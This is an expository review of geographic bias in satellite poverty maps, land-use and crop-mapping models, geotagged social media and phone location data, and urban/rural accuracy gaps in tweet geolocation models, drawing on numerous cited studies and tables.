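Satellites photograph nearly all of the Earth's land, so a model that uses their images rarely lacks input. Clouds spoil many images, but a Landsat satellite returns to the same spot every 16 days, so developers can choose clear images. Labels are much scarcer. Measuring a village's wealth requires interviewing people there, and survey teams reach only a small sample of villages.

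Geographic skew therefore lies mainly in the labels, so these models should be a good test of the second prediction, that models err more where coverage is thin. But two other factors could also explain larger errors. Some urban or rural landscapes may be hard to interpret from above, and models may misjudge poor places because of their poverty rather than a lack of labels. Researchers also cannot measure the error in a district that no survey has reached.

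### How a satellite poverty map is made

Most labels for Africa come from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a programme funded by the US Agency for International Development. Interviewers visit households in a sample of clusters, each roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood. Researchers score each household on its possessions and housing, using a measure such as the International Wealth Index, which runs from 0 (none of the listed assets) to 100 (all of them). They use each cluster's average score as its label.

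*Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping* (Pettersson and Daoud, 2025) used 37 surveys with about 16,600 clusters in 25 sub-Saharan countries. GeoNames, an incomplete gazetteer, lists more than 167,000 settlements in the same countries.

To protect privacy, the survey programme shifts each cluster's published coordinates in a random direction, by up to 2 kilometres for urban clusters, up to 5 for 99 per cent of rural clusters and up to 10 for the rest. Developers often cut out a square image, 6.72 kilometres on each side, around the published point. If every distance in the range is equally likely, that square always includes the true centre of an urban cluster but misses about a quarter of the rural ones. Pettersson and Daoud used a smaller area, a circle 500 metres in radius, which would contain the true centre of a quarter of urban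 clusters and a tenth of rural ones. The privacy rule makes rural labels less reliable than urban ones, although this matters less where neighbouring villages are similar.

Pettersson and Daoud tried to correct for the displacement by spreading each label over all the settlements where the interviews might have taken place. This made the model worse, lowering its R² from 0.55 to 0.47, where 1 would be perfect. They suspected that GeoNames was part of the cause, because it probably over-represents larger and more accessible settlements.

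The next step turns each image into a list of numbers, called features. Some developers train a neural network to find useful features. MOSAIKS, a method that needs less computation, passes thousands of small random filters over the image and records how strongly each one responds. Finally, a regression uses the surveyed places to estimate a weight for each feature, and applies those weights to images of everywhere else. The images don't show a household's possessions, so the model relies on visible things that tend to go with wealth, such as roads, dense building and lights at night.

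### Accuracy within towns and within the countryside

Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, tested such maps in ten countries. They used DHS wealth scores in Colombia, Honduras, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and the Philippines, an index of household assets in Mexico, estimated consumption in India and household income in the United States. In each country they trained a regression on MOSAIKS features from 75 per cent of the surveyed areas and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 100 random splits.

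The main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks areas by wealth in exactly the right order and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the true one. It ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 across whole countries, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 among urban areas alone and 0.40 to 0.82 among rural areas alone. In every country, at least one of the urban and rural figures was more than 0.09 below the national figure.

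Aiken and colleagues concluded that much of the models' national accuracy comes from distinguishing urban from rural places. In Peru, a model that predicts only whether a place is urban ranks places by wealth with a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.83 for the wealth model. In Honduras, the correlations are 0.75 and 0.82. This distinction explains less of the accuracy in India (0.26 and 0.74) and the United States (0.24 and 0.71), where the wealth models must be detecting other differences.

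Part of the drop in R² would occur even if a model's errors were equally large everywhere. If the variance of wealth across a country is 1 and the variance of the model's errors is 0.35, R² is 0.65. If the variance of wealth among villages is 0.5, the same errors give an R² of 0.30 there. A lower R² within the countryside is therefore weak evidence of larger errors, though it is a problem for an agency that has to choose between villages.

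A pattern in the results also fits the second prediction. In all ten countries, the models were more accurate in whichever group, urban or rural, had more labelled areas. Rural areas made up 30 to 42 per cent of the labelled areas in Colombia, Peru and the United States, where the models were more accurate in towns. They made up 56 to 94 per cent in the other seven countries, where the models were more accurate in the countryside.

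But the labels may not be the cause. A country that classes most of its areas as urban probably has urban areas ranging from slums to small market towns, and a wider range of wealth makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Retraining each model on equal numbers of urban and rural labels, and testing it on the same areas as before, would help separate the two explanations.

### Why poor places look richer than they are

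On average, the models in Aiken and colleagues' study overestimated wealth in rural areas and underestimated it in urban ones. The likely cause is shrinkage towards the mean, which affects almost any model trained to minimise squared error.

Imagine two villages that look identical from above, one with a wealth score of 10 and the other with 30. The model must give both the same answer, and the answer with the smallest squared error is 20. In general, the best prediction for an image is the average wealth of all the places that look like it. Averages vary less than the individual values behind them, so the predictions are less spread out than the truth. If ŷ is the prediction and y the true value, the slope of a line fitted to predictions against true values is

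slope = Cov(ŷ, y) / Var(y) = Var(ŷ) / Var(y) = R²

The middle step holds for an ideal model, whose errors are unrelated to its predictions. With an R² of 0.75, such a model would typically predict that a village 20 points poorer than average is only 15 points poorer.

Real models come close to this. In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) trained a network on satellite images of about 69,000 DHS clusters in 30 African countries. R² was between 0.74 and 0.76, and the slope was 0.79. The network overestimated wealth in poor regions and underestimated it in rich ones. Shrinkage can also mislead people who evaluate aid. If gains in wealth show up in satellite images the same way as differences between villages do, a project that raises wealth by 5 points will appear to raise it by about 4.

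Representative data does not prevent this structural bias. With a million more villages in the training set, the model would estimate the average of 20 more precisely, but it would still predict 20 for both villages. Each label also averages only 20 to 30 households, so some of the variation between clusters is chance that no image could reveal. Scarce labels can add to the bias, because a model trained on few very rich or very poor places is more likely to predict values close to those common in its training data.

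Whether a wealth map looks biased depends on how the places used to check it are chosen. Among all the places that an ideal model scores at 20, the true average is 20, so choosing places by their score reveals no error on average. If the villages that are poorest by their true wealth are chosen instead, the map overestimates the wealth of most of them.

In this account, the model overestimates the wealth of poor areas in general, and rural areas are poorer on average. To check how much of the pattern needed a more specific explanation, Aiken and colleagues added random noise as large as the satellite model's errors to the true wealth figures and ranked the areas again. In most countries, the noisy figures also ranked rural areas as too rich, usually by more than the satellite model did. General inaccuracy is therefore enough to explain most of that bias.

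In the Philippines and the United States, by contrast, noise made rural areas rank as too rich, but the satellite models ranked them as too poor. Aiken and colleagues suggested that the models had learned to treat built-up land as a sign of wealth and so failed to identify the urban poor.

### Who receives aid

Governments and aid agencies already use satellite poverty maps to direct social assistance, for example in Togo, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Aiken and colleagues simulated a programme that gives aid to the poorest 20 per cent of areas in each country. They compared the areas selected from survey data with those selected from satellite predictions.

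| Country | Rural share of aided areas, survey | Rural share of aided areas, satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 88.9% | 84.7% |
| Honduras | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| India | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Indonesia | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Kenya | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Mexico | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Nigeria | 93.1% | 90.7% |
| Peru | 97.4% | 92.4% |
| Philippines | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| United States | 50.0% | 52.1% |

The rural share of aided areas falls by up to five percentage points in eight countries and rises by two or three in the other two. These shifts are small for rural areas but can be large for the urban poor. In the Philippines, the urban share falls by about a third, from 9.7 to 6.4 per cent.

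The shift in who gets aid in such a programme comes from errors in ranking areas. Shrinkage alone would not change who gets aid, because pulling every prediction towards the mean by the same proportion keeps the ranking the same. In Honduras, almost all of the poorest fifth of areas are rural. An error that pushes one of them out of the programme may let an urban area in, but so few urban areas belong in the poorest fifth that errors can rarely replace one with a rural area.

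Aiken and colleagues also tested their two explanations on the 100 random splits. If reliance on urban form causes the misallocation, rural areas should gain more aid in the splits where predicted wealth follows predicted urbanisation most closely. The correlation between rural gain and this closeness was 0.47 in the United States and 0.19 in the Philippines, but between −0.11 and 0.12 everywhere else. The equivalent correlation for shrinkage was −0.31 in Kenya, in the expected direction, and no stronger than −0.13 in the other nine countries. With 100 splits, correlations below about 0.2 in magnitude could easily be due to chance. The urban-form explanation therefore has decent support in the United States and the shrinkage explanation has some in Kenya, but for most countries this test cannot distinguish between them.

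The shift between town and country is also small compared with the total error. The simulated programme reached only 54 to 71 per cent of the areas that should have qualified, so in every country at least 29 per cent of the poorest areas got nothing. Most of them must have lost their place to areas of the same type, urban or rural. Programmes restricted to the countryside reached 38 to 73 per cent of their intended areas, and those restricted to towns reached 46 to 65 per cent. An audit that checked only the balance between town and country would miss most of these errors.

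Shrinkage towards the average matters more directly when a programme uses a fixed poverty line. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries and set the poverty line at a wealth score of 20, well below the average of about 32. The model wrongly placed 20 per cent of the poor neighbourhoods above the line and 13 per cent of the others below it. One would expect this imbalance if the predictions shrink towards an average that is above the line.

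That model's R² of 0.75 matches the best earlier work, but its estimates for individual neighbourhoods are still very uncertain. For the median neighbourhood, the range that should contain the true score 90 per cent of the time is 28.7 points wide. A range that wide, centred on the average score, runs from homes with basic floors and few durable goods to homes with televisions and refrigerators.

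The study proposes letting the model abstain when it is uncertain. Places it confidently classifies as below the line receive aid, places it confidently classifies as above the line do not, and survey teams visit the rest. With each type of mistake limited to 5 per cent, the model could classify 69 per cent of neighbourhoods. In simulations for 17 countries, using models trained without surveys from the country in question, the scheme delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood on average than either surveying everyone or giving aid to everyone. But the limit on mistakes applies to the population as a whole, so the scheme could still exclude far more than 5 per cent of the eligible places in a remote province. It also assumes that the places surveyed to set the limits resemble those where the agency applies them.

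Uncertainty ranges were wide in most of relatively wealthy North Africa, but not in Egypt, so uncertainty doesn't simply follow poverty. The number of nearby surveys or the landscape might explain the difference, but a map of the ranges cannot show which.

### Land use and the worst-scoring region

Regional gaps also appear when models classify land use. The best-known test is FMoW-WILDS, part of the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020). The model assigns each satellite image to one of 62 categories, such as shopping mall or road bridge. It is trained on images taken between 2002 and 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018. Its score is its accuracy in the worst of five regions: Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania.

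The training set has far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas, and *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that models generally did worst in Africa. This fits the second prediction, but models usually did better in Oceania, which had even fewer training images. Perhaps Oceania's buildings look more like those in the regions that supplied most of the data.

*OT on the Map* provides evidence that resemblance between countries matters. It trained a model on each of 25 countries from the same collection, tested it on the others, and compared it with a model trained locally. Accuracy fell further when the two countries were less alike, with a rank correlation of about 0.65 between dissimilarity and the drop in accuracy. Dissimilarity was measured from coordinates alone, using a location encoder trained on geotagged photographs. Physical distance predicted the drop less well. All 25 countries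 had plenty of labels, so scarcity cannot explain these results, but the experiment also provides little evidence about countries where labels are scarce.

A newer experiment suggests that African land use isn't inherently hard to classify. Kaur, Purohit and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrain Where?*, trained and tested models within each continent, using fewer than 5,000 labelled images from each. The order reversed, with all the models scoring highest on African images and lowest on European ones. Africa's poor results in FMoW-WILDS may therefore be due in large part to its small share of the labels. However, the experiment used the 20 most common categories on each continent, and the African categories may have been easier to tell apart.

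### Foundation models when labels are scarce

If an Earth-observation foundation model learns general features of landscapes from its mostly unlabelled pretraining images, a few local labels might be enough to adapt it to a thinly surveyed country.

AlphaEarth Foundations, from Google DeepMind, summarises each 10-metre square of land for each year as a list of 64 numbers, called an embedding. It learned to do this by reconstructing satellite, radar, laser and climate measurements. Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEarth Foundations* that the training set contained more than 3 billion observations. Some of the sources are geographically skewed, including a land-cover map of the United States and Wikipedia articles linked to wildlife sightings.

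With the largest sets of labels, mostly a few hundred per category, AlphaEarth reduced errors by about 24 per cent on average compared with the next-best method for each task. The reduction was 10 per cent with ten labels per category and 4 per cent with one, which suggests that broad pretraining may not make up for a lack of labels.

The evaluation is less informative about how performance varies by region. Ten of its 15 tests used data from the United States, Canada or Europe, three were global, and two were African. AlphaEarth made one of its larger improvements on a map of African cropland, but identifying crops in Ethiopia was the only one of the 11 mapping tasks without a clear improvement. That task also had the fewest labels, at most 49 per category, which could explain the result as easily as anything about Ethiopian farms.

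In *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping*, Goyal, Sar and colleagues (2026) tested how well crop classifiers work outside the places they were trained on. Within the United States, a classifier using AlphaEarth embeddings scored 0.82 out of 1 at identifying crops in counties left out of training. Simpler features, such as how green a field is through the season, scored 0.37 to 0.45. When the researchers moved models between the United States and India without any local labels, those using the embeddings kept only 16 to 28 per cent of the accuracy they had within a single region, while those using greenness and seasonal features kept 60 to 93 per cent.

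Training on fifty labelled local fields per crop recovered most of the lost performance. Classifiers trained only on those fields scored 0.64 and 0.97 in the two directions of transfer. Adding the other continent's data lowered the scores to 0.50 and 0.92, which shows that distant data can make a classifier worse. The gain from local data fits the third prediction, that data from thinly covered places reduces the error there.

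The test does not isolate the effect of label density, because the fields also differ greatly in size. The median Indian field was 0.15 hectares and the median American one 36 hectares. Each embedding for India averaged a 2.56-hectare square, about 17 times the size of the median field, so it mixed in neighbours' crops. It also covered the calendar year 2021, which included only the second half of the growing season. Some of the loss may come from these mismatches in area and dates. But location also matters within one country, since *Inferring Height from Earth Embeddings* (2026) cites a study of American farms in which AlphaEarth did well with local training data but transferred poorly to other areas.

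Results for wealth are somewhat better. In Pettersson and Daoud's study of 25 sub-Saharan countries, AlphaEarth embeddings gave an R² of 0.55 on surveys left out of training, or 0.57 when the model also used information about nearby settlements. Several countries had another survey in the training data, so the result only partly shows how well the model works in new countries.

In *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) describe Tempov, a model they built specifically to monitor wealth and pretrained on three million pairs of Landsat images from about 250,000 settlements around the world. In Malawi, it needed only 144 survey clusters, a tenth of the sample, to reach about the same accuracy as other foundation models using the full survey. However, Tempov had first learned from Malawi's complete 2008 census, and countries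 with no usable census could not supply comparable data.

A single Tempov model for Africa explained wealth about as well as separate models for each country, with an R² of 0.63 compared with 0.64. When Zheng and colleagues left a country out of training, the squared correlation between predicted and true wealth stayed above 0.65, but the predicted levels of wealth became less reliable, which correlation does not measure. A government could therefore use the map to rank its own districts, but until it had some local surveys, it would be unwise to apply a fixed poverty line to the map or compare its districts with a neighbouring country's. With pretraining, a country seems to need fewer labels, but still some.

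New labels may become harder to get. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud wrote in 2025 that further DHS data were unlikely after the cuts to the US aid agency that paid for them.

### Where the pretraining images come from

Developers concerned about geographic bias often try to spread their pretraining images evenly over the globe. To test whether this helps, Kaur and colleagues pretrained the same model, SatMAE, on different sets of about 700,000 images. Each set came either from a single continent or in equal shares from six. They then tested each version of the model on data balanced between continents.

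| Pretraining images | Land-use accuracy | R² for population density |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 33% | 0.23 |
| North America | 32% | 0.22 |
| South America | 27% | 0.20 |
| Asia | 27% | 0.20 |
| Equal shares of six continents | 23% | 0.17 |
| Oceania | 23% | 0.14 |
| Africa | 15% | 0.08 |
| No pretraining | 12% | 0.03 |

The model trained on European images performed best, and the one trained on the balanced set came fifth. When models were tested on land use one continent at a time, North America was the only continent where training on local images beat training on European ones.

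Performance seemed to depend on how much variety each image contained. Kaur and colleagues measured the spread of pixel values within images, which was highest in the European set and much lower in the African one. Across ten pretraining datasets, this spread correlated with performance at 0.84, while the balance between continents correlated at 0.42, which could be chance. Ten datasets is a small sample, and all the tests used one type of model. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *How Does the Spatial Distribution of Pre-training Data Affect Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2025), found that balanced, global sets often beat regional ones, and that the best choice may depend on the model.

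If the newer result holds, the third prediction applies much better to labels than to unlabelled images. Fifty labelled Indian fields were more useful than a large American dataset, but 700,000 unlabelled African images were less useful than the same number from Europe, even for work on Africa.

It is hard to say which current model has the smallest regional gap. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) examined 152 papers and found that differences in test procedures make published scores difficult to compare. In *geo-eval-harness*, Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on 100 models. When they compared pairs of the ten best classification models on a single dataset, the margins of error overlapped 73 per cent of the time. Splitting the results by region leaves fewer test images per score, so differences between models within a region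 would usually be even less certain. Measures designed for geographic bias, such as those in *GeoBS* (2025), are limited by the same shortage of test data.

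## Geotagged posts and phone location data

Household surveys aim to represent everybody, whereas geotagged posts and phone location records are by-products of other activities. People appear in this data only if they own a suitable phone, use the right platform or app, agree to share their location and produce enough records to be counted. Each step can exclude more people in some places than in others, and the effects multiply. If rural people passed each of the four steps at 80 per cent of the urban rate, the proportion of rural residents who appear in the data would be 41 per cent (0.8⁴) of the urban proportion.

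### Urban bias on Twitter, Flickr and Foursquare

Hecht and Stephens (2014), in *A Tale of Cities*, measured the combined result for three platforms in the United States. They analysed 56.7 million geotagged tweets, 52 million Flickr photographs and 11.1 million check-ins from Foursquare, an app on which people posted which bar or shop they were visiting. Only 1 to 3 per cent of tweets carried coordinates at the time.

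Hecht and Stephens assigned Twitter users to home counties, since a tweet sent from Yosemite National Park may well come from a San Franciscan on holiday. They used two rules, one choosing the county where a person posted most and the other accepting any county where the person had posted at least twice, ten or more days apart. The table compares the centres of large cities with entirely rural counties.

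| Per resident | Urban-to-rural ratio, most posts | Urban-to-rural ratio, ten days apart |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Flickr photographs | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Foursquare users | 24.4 | 8.7 |
| Foursquare check-ins | 23.1 | 18.4 |

These ratios support the first prediction, that coverage follows human factors, but the size of the skew depends heavily on the platform. Foursquare is of little use to people with only a few shops within driving distance. The number of Flickr users per resident was not significantly related to how urban a county was, apparently because tourists still distorted the figures. Nine of the ten counties with the most Flickr users per resident contained a national park or similar attraction. Counted by raw geotags, San Juan County in Colorado, which has a scenic highway and very few residents, had 1.19 Flickr users per resident.

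In *The Geography and Importance of Localness in Geotagged Social Media*, Johnson, Sengupta and colleagues (2016) estimated that locals posted about 75 per cent of the content on Twitter, Flickr and Swarm (the successor to Foursquare's check-in service). The estimate depends on how a local is defined, and four definitions gave figures between 58 and 91 per cent for the same set of tweets. Under one of them, the ten-day rule, locals wrote 82 per cent of the tweets in counties where over 90 per cent of people live in urban areas, but only 63 per cent where under 10 per cent do. A model that learns about rural life from geotagged tweets has few examples, and more than a third of them may come from visitors.

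Visitors can change the results of a study even when every coordinate is correct. Johnson, Sengupta and colleagues repeated an earlier study that ranked American places by how happy the words in their tweets were. When they reassigned visitors' tweets to the visitors' home areas, the order of the states hardly changed, but St. Louis County, Missouri, fell from 162nd to 657th among counties. Some of the tweets came from the aftermath of Michael Brown's death there, and tweets by visitors who did not share the residents' mood had apparently hidden it.

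### Coordinates or profiles

Researchers can locate tweets by their GPS coordinates or by the place users name in their profiles. Pavalanathan and Eisenstein (2015), in *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data*, compared the two methods in the ten largest US metropolitan areas, estimating users' ages from first names and birth records. Users who attached GPS coordinates were on average about two years younger than those located through their profiles, and slightly more of them were women (51.5 compared with 49.3 per cent).

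The GPS tweets were also skewed within each metropolitan area. Brooklyn had too few for its population and Manhattan too many, perhaps because people tweet from work or on a night out. Pavalanathan and Eisenstein resampled the tweets to match the population of each county, but this changed the users' average age by less than a tenth of a year, and a pilot comparison showed few changes in language.

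They then trained a model to guess which of the ten areas a user lived in from the words in their tweets. It was more accurate for men and for older people, probably because older men often mention local sports teams and other things by name. It was less accurate for younger people, even though they were overrepresented in the GPS sample. This goes against a simple version of the second prediction, although it concerns groups of people rather than places. People who use GPS tags also write more, which makes them easier to locate, so a test on GPS-tagged tweets probably overstates such a model's accuracy for other users.

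### Access since Twitter became X

These studies describe Twitter from 2013 to 2015, when researchers could collect tweets in bulk from a public feed. *The Rise and Fall of Twitter Data in Urban Analytics* (Smith, Gould and Manley, 2025) reports that in 2023 the company, now called X, cut its free allowance from 500,000 posts a month to 1,500. In 2024 it charged $5,000 a month for up to a million posts. Johnson, Sengupta and colleagues collected 51.2 million geotagged tweets in one month of 2014. At the 2024 rate, collecting that many would take more than four years and cost over $250,000, unless the researchers negotiated a larger contract.

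Smith and colleagues found 1,409 urban studies that used social media data, and 36 per cent of them used data from Twitter. Twitter's share has been falling since 2022. The fall began before Twitter introduced new prices for data access, so cost can't be the only reason. The Chinese platform Weibo has gained share, which probably shifts the skew towards Chinese cities rather than removing it.

Coordinates are still rare. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of attitudes to homelessness, found them on fewer than 1 per cent of posts in a 2025 sample from X. It inferred most locations, first from profiles, then from the content of posts and finally from a user's friends, and could then place about 80 per cent of users. Errors in such inferences can skew the data further.

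### Phone records checked against voters

Phone location data come from companies that buy or collect GPS records from apps, such as those for weather and navigation. The companies seldom disclose which apps they use, so outsiders need an independent count of people to judge the data's coverage.

In *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*, Coston, Lu and colleagues (2020) used election records to check phone location data for bias. Officials in North Carolina record who voted in person at each polling place, with their age and often their race. The researchers matched 539,607 voters in the 2018 election to 558 polling places in data from SafeGraph, a company that tracked about 47 million American devices. For each polling place, they took the number of devices on election day, subtracted the average for the days before and after, and divided by the number of voters.

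Coverage was lower at polling places with more voters over 65 (a rank correlation of −0.14) and with more non-white voters (−0.11). To test whether permanent features of the buildings explained this, Coston and colleagues repeated the calculation for 40 ordinary weekdays. The election-day correlations were more negative than nearly all of the weekday ones.

Those correlations are weak, but their effects add up in places with high shares of both older and non-white voters. If a health agency distributed masks in proportion to the devices SafeGraph recorded, polling places with above-median shares of both groups would get 13 per cent of the masks, although they had 21 per cent of the voters. Those with below-median shares of both would get 33 per cent of the masks, although they had 25 per cent of the voters. SafeGraph's own analysis had compared its data with the census nationally and concluded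 that the data were well sampled across demographic groups.

Turnout estimates for individual polling places were also very uncertain. Where SafeGraph recorded about 20 extra devices, the true number of voters ranged from roughly 300 to 2,300, and age and race explain only a little of that variation. The audit compared polling places rather than individual voters, so it cannot show that an older voter was less likely to be recorded than a younger one at the same polling place.

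### Two phone datasets for one country

A newer audit suggests that phone data have no single pattern of skew. *One country, multiple portraits* (Cabrera, Rowe and colleagues, 2026) compared two phone datasets from early 2020 with the March 2020 census in all 2,478 Mexican municipalities. One dataset counted users of Facebook's phone app who had turned on location sharing. The other came from Veraset, a company that combines records from many apps.

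| | Facebook | Veraset |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of coverage | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Moran's I | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Correlation of coverage with population | 0.07 | 0.51 |

Veraset's coverage was higher where people had more internet access, phones, income, education and cars, while Facebook's depended more on the size and age of the population. Within the same country, wealth would have predicted Veraset's coverage well and Facebook's much less well. Meta also deletes counts of fewer than ten Facebook users to protect privacy, which can erase sparsely populated areas from the data.

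Users of phone data often check only that the number of devices rises with the number of residents. Cabrera and colleagues warn that this is not enough. In their figures, Veraset's coverage rose with population to the power 0.35, so a municipality with ten times the people had about 2.2 times the coverage and would have about 22 times as many devices. Devices and residents would still correlate strongly, even though coverage was uneven. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.75 for devices tracked by the company Cuebiq in Boston and New York neighbourhoods, and adjusts for the remaining differences. The same check was not possible for a second supplier, Placer.ai, because it does not release records for individual devices.

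A device count also doesn't show how much data each device contributes. *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon* (den Nijs, Omodei and Sekara, 2025) covers GPS records from the ten largest US cities in April 2019. In New York, a fifth of the people produced about 60 per cent of the records. In all ten cities, neighbourhoods with more poverty or more Black residents tended to produce fewer records per person, but the strength of the effect varied. High poverty lowered the expected number of records per person by up to 14.5 per cent in Phoenix and 4.9 per cent in San Jose.

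The most educated neighbourhoods produced up to 7 per cent fewer records than the median in New York but up to 25 per cent more in San Antonio. Analysts commonly exclude people with few records, which would tend to remove more people from poor neighbourhoods than from rich ones.

### Guessing where a tweet came from

The audits show skew in the data but do not test any model trained on them. In *The Effect of Population and “Structural” Biases on Social Media-based Algorithms*, Johnson, McMahon and colleagues (2017) tested models for geolocation, the task of inferring where a post or user is. They retrained two published algorithms of very different design, each with different shares of urban and rural data.

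The text-based algorithm learns from tweets with known coordinates. For every word, it fits a probability map, made of overlapping bell-shaped bumps, of where tweets containing that word come from. "Yosemite" might give one narrow bump in California, while the map for "lunch" would roughly follow where people tweet across the whole country. The algorithm makes similar maps for the user's time zone, language and profile location. To place a new tweet, it combines the relevant maps, giving some more weight than others, and picks the most probable area.

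The network-based algorithm locates users through their contacts, not through what they write about. It links two users if each has mentioned the other by name, and starts from a set of users whose homes are known. It then assigns each user linked to that set the median location of that user's located contacts. These newly located users help to locate their own contacts, and the process runs for five rounds. The method relies on people mostly talking to others who live nearby, and it cannot locate anyone without a chain of links to a known user.

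Johnson, McMahon and colleagues trained the text model on 30,000 tweets at a time and the network model on up to 24,000 users. They classed large metropolitan counties as urban and counties outside any metropolitan area as rural, and kept the test data in their natural proportions. They counted a guess within 100 kilometres as correct, but thresholds from 20 to 500 kilometres gave similar patterns.

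### What rebalancing changed

The text model assigned a location to nearly every tweet, so one accuracy figure is enough. In the mixed training sets, the remaining tweets came from smaller metropolitan areas.

| Training tweets | Urban accuracy | Rural accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| As collected (64% urban, 9% rural) | 23.0% | 9.9% | 20.6% |
| Matched to population (55% urban, 15% rural) | 22.1% | 10.5% | 20.4% |
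| Urban only | 27.6% | 4.9% | 19.5% |
| Rural only | 5.0% | 17.9% | 6.8% |

Matching the training data to the population reduced the rural disadvantage only from 13.1 to 11.6 percentage points. By itself, the remaining gap is weak evidence of structural bias, because matching raised the number of rural tweets only from about 2,700 to 4,500, and there were still almost four times as many urban ones.

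The separate urban and rural models are a fairer test because each was trained on 30,000 tweets from its own type of area. The urban model was 27.6 per cent accurate and the rural model 17.9 per cent. This 9.7-point gap is about three-quarters of the original one. Even with up to twice as much training data, the rural model did worse on rural tweets than the ordinary mixed model did on urban ones. Scarce rural data therefore explains part of the disadvantage, but most of it seems to be structural.

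The experiment also supports the third prediction, that data from thinly covered places reduces the error there. With the number of training tweets held fixed, training only on rural tweets raised rural accuracy from 9.9 to 17.9 per cent, while training only on urban tweets halved it. New data can therefore be useful even if it cannot close the gap.

For the network model, precision is again the share of answers that are correct, but recall here means the share of users who get any answer. The last column multiplies the two for a rough estimate of the share of all users the model placed correctly.

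| Training users | Precision, urban / rural | Recall, urban / rural | Placed correctly, urban / rural |
|---|---|---|---|
| As collected (75% urban, 5% rural) | 25.7% / 20.6% | 13.1% / 8.1% | 3.4% / 1.7% |
| Matched to population (55% urban, 15% rural) | 20.6% / 39.2% | 12.4% / 9.5% | 2.6% / 3.7% |
| Urban only | 27.0% / 5.0% | 13.3% / 9.0% | 3.6% / 0.5% |
| Rural only | 1.0% / 59.2% | 4.6% / 8.4% | under 0.1% / 5.0% |

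Rebalancing the training data nearly doubled the model's precision for rural users, raising it well above the urban figure. Johnson, McMahon and colleagues still saw some structural bias, because even the rural-only version gave answers for just 8.4 per cent of rural users, while every version trained on any urban users gave answers for at least 12.4 per cent of urban users. But after rebalancing, the rural answers were accurate enough that the model correctly placed a larger share of rural users than of urban users. By that measure, skewed data could account for all of the original rural disadvantage. The estimate is rough, because the model placed very few rural or urban users and the rural-only version had only 6,000 training examples.

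### Why the text model stayed worse in the countryside

Johnson, McMahon and colleagues offered several explanations but did not test them separately. About 90 per cent of the network links between users with known homes joined people from the same kind of county, so adding rural users helps locate their rural contacts but has little effect on urban users. The text model uses the same word maps for everyone. If people all over the country use a place name or phrase, its map peaks in the cities, where most users are, and the model shifts rural tweets containing it towards them.

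Rural tweets also contain fewer clues to their location. Tweets from the most urban counties had 25 per cent more words that could be tied to a place than tweets from the most rural ones. More rural training data would not fix this, because a test tweet with no place names would still have none.

Another possible cause is the fixed distances built into many text models, such as the size of a grid cell or the width of a probability curve. The name of a high school's mascot identifies a small area in a city but a large one in the countryside, where school districts are bigger, so no single distance suits both. A designer could change these distances, whereas the lack of place names is inherent in the task.

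A simpler reason may also be that urban users cluster around a limited number of large cities, so a crude guess at a nearby city often lands within 100 kilometres. Rural users are scattered over most of the country.

A developer who looks only at overall accuracy has little reason to fix the gap between urban and rural accuracy. The text model's best overall score, 21.0 per cent, came after the researchers removed a quarter of the rural tweets and added urban ones. That is too close to the usual 20.6 per cent to be a reliable improvement, but rural accuracy fell to 6.8 per cent. Even the ordinary text model places urban tweets correctly 2.3 times as often as rural ones, so maps made with it add to the urban skew in who tweets. The lower rural accuracy does, however, give some privacy to rural users who don't want strangers to find them.

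### Newer geolocation models

Later text models have the same weakness to very different degrees. In *A Practical Guide for the Effective Evaluation of Twitter User Geolocation*, Mourad, Scholer and colleagues (2019) evaluated fifteen of these models, including eleven from a 2016 competition to predict the home cities of users worldwide. They compared ordinary accuracy, which mostly reflects performance on large cities, with recall averaged over cities, which gives every city equal weight regardless of size.

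| Competition entry | Users placed in the right city | Same, with every city weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| CSIRO | 52.9% | 43.2% |
| Fuji Xerox | 47.6% | 27.9% |
| IBM | 22.5% | 4.9% |

The entry from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, lost less than a fifth of its score when every city counted equally. Fuji Xerox's entry lost about two-fifths and IBM's nearly four-fifths. The organisers gave all the teams the same list of tweets, so these differences suggest that a model's design and choice of inputs strongly affect its geographic bias. IBM's entry used only the text of tweets, while the other two also used profile locations and time zones. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because tweets disappear over time and one team found about a quarter of them missing.

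Many recent models guess locations from photographs instead. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) tested vision-language models, which take images and text as input, and found they averaged 48.8 per cent accuracy in developed regions and 41.7 per cent in less developed ones. *GeoBiaset* (2026) cites a benchmark with gaps of up to 42 per cent between the best and worst regions. It also cites a test within South Korea in which the models' guesses skewed towards urban centres, much as the text model's word maps peak in cities.

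Thin coverage is one likely cause. *CityBench* (2024) compared three cities where models located street photographs well (New York, London and Paris) with three where they did badly (Shanghai, Cape Town and Nairobi). The second group had far fewer Google results and Wikipedia entries. Six hand-picked cities are weak evidence, and other causes are likely, according to the paper. None of these tests involved retraining a model on a different mix of places, so they cannot separate data skew from structural bias as the 2017 experiment did.

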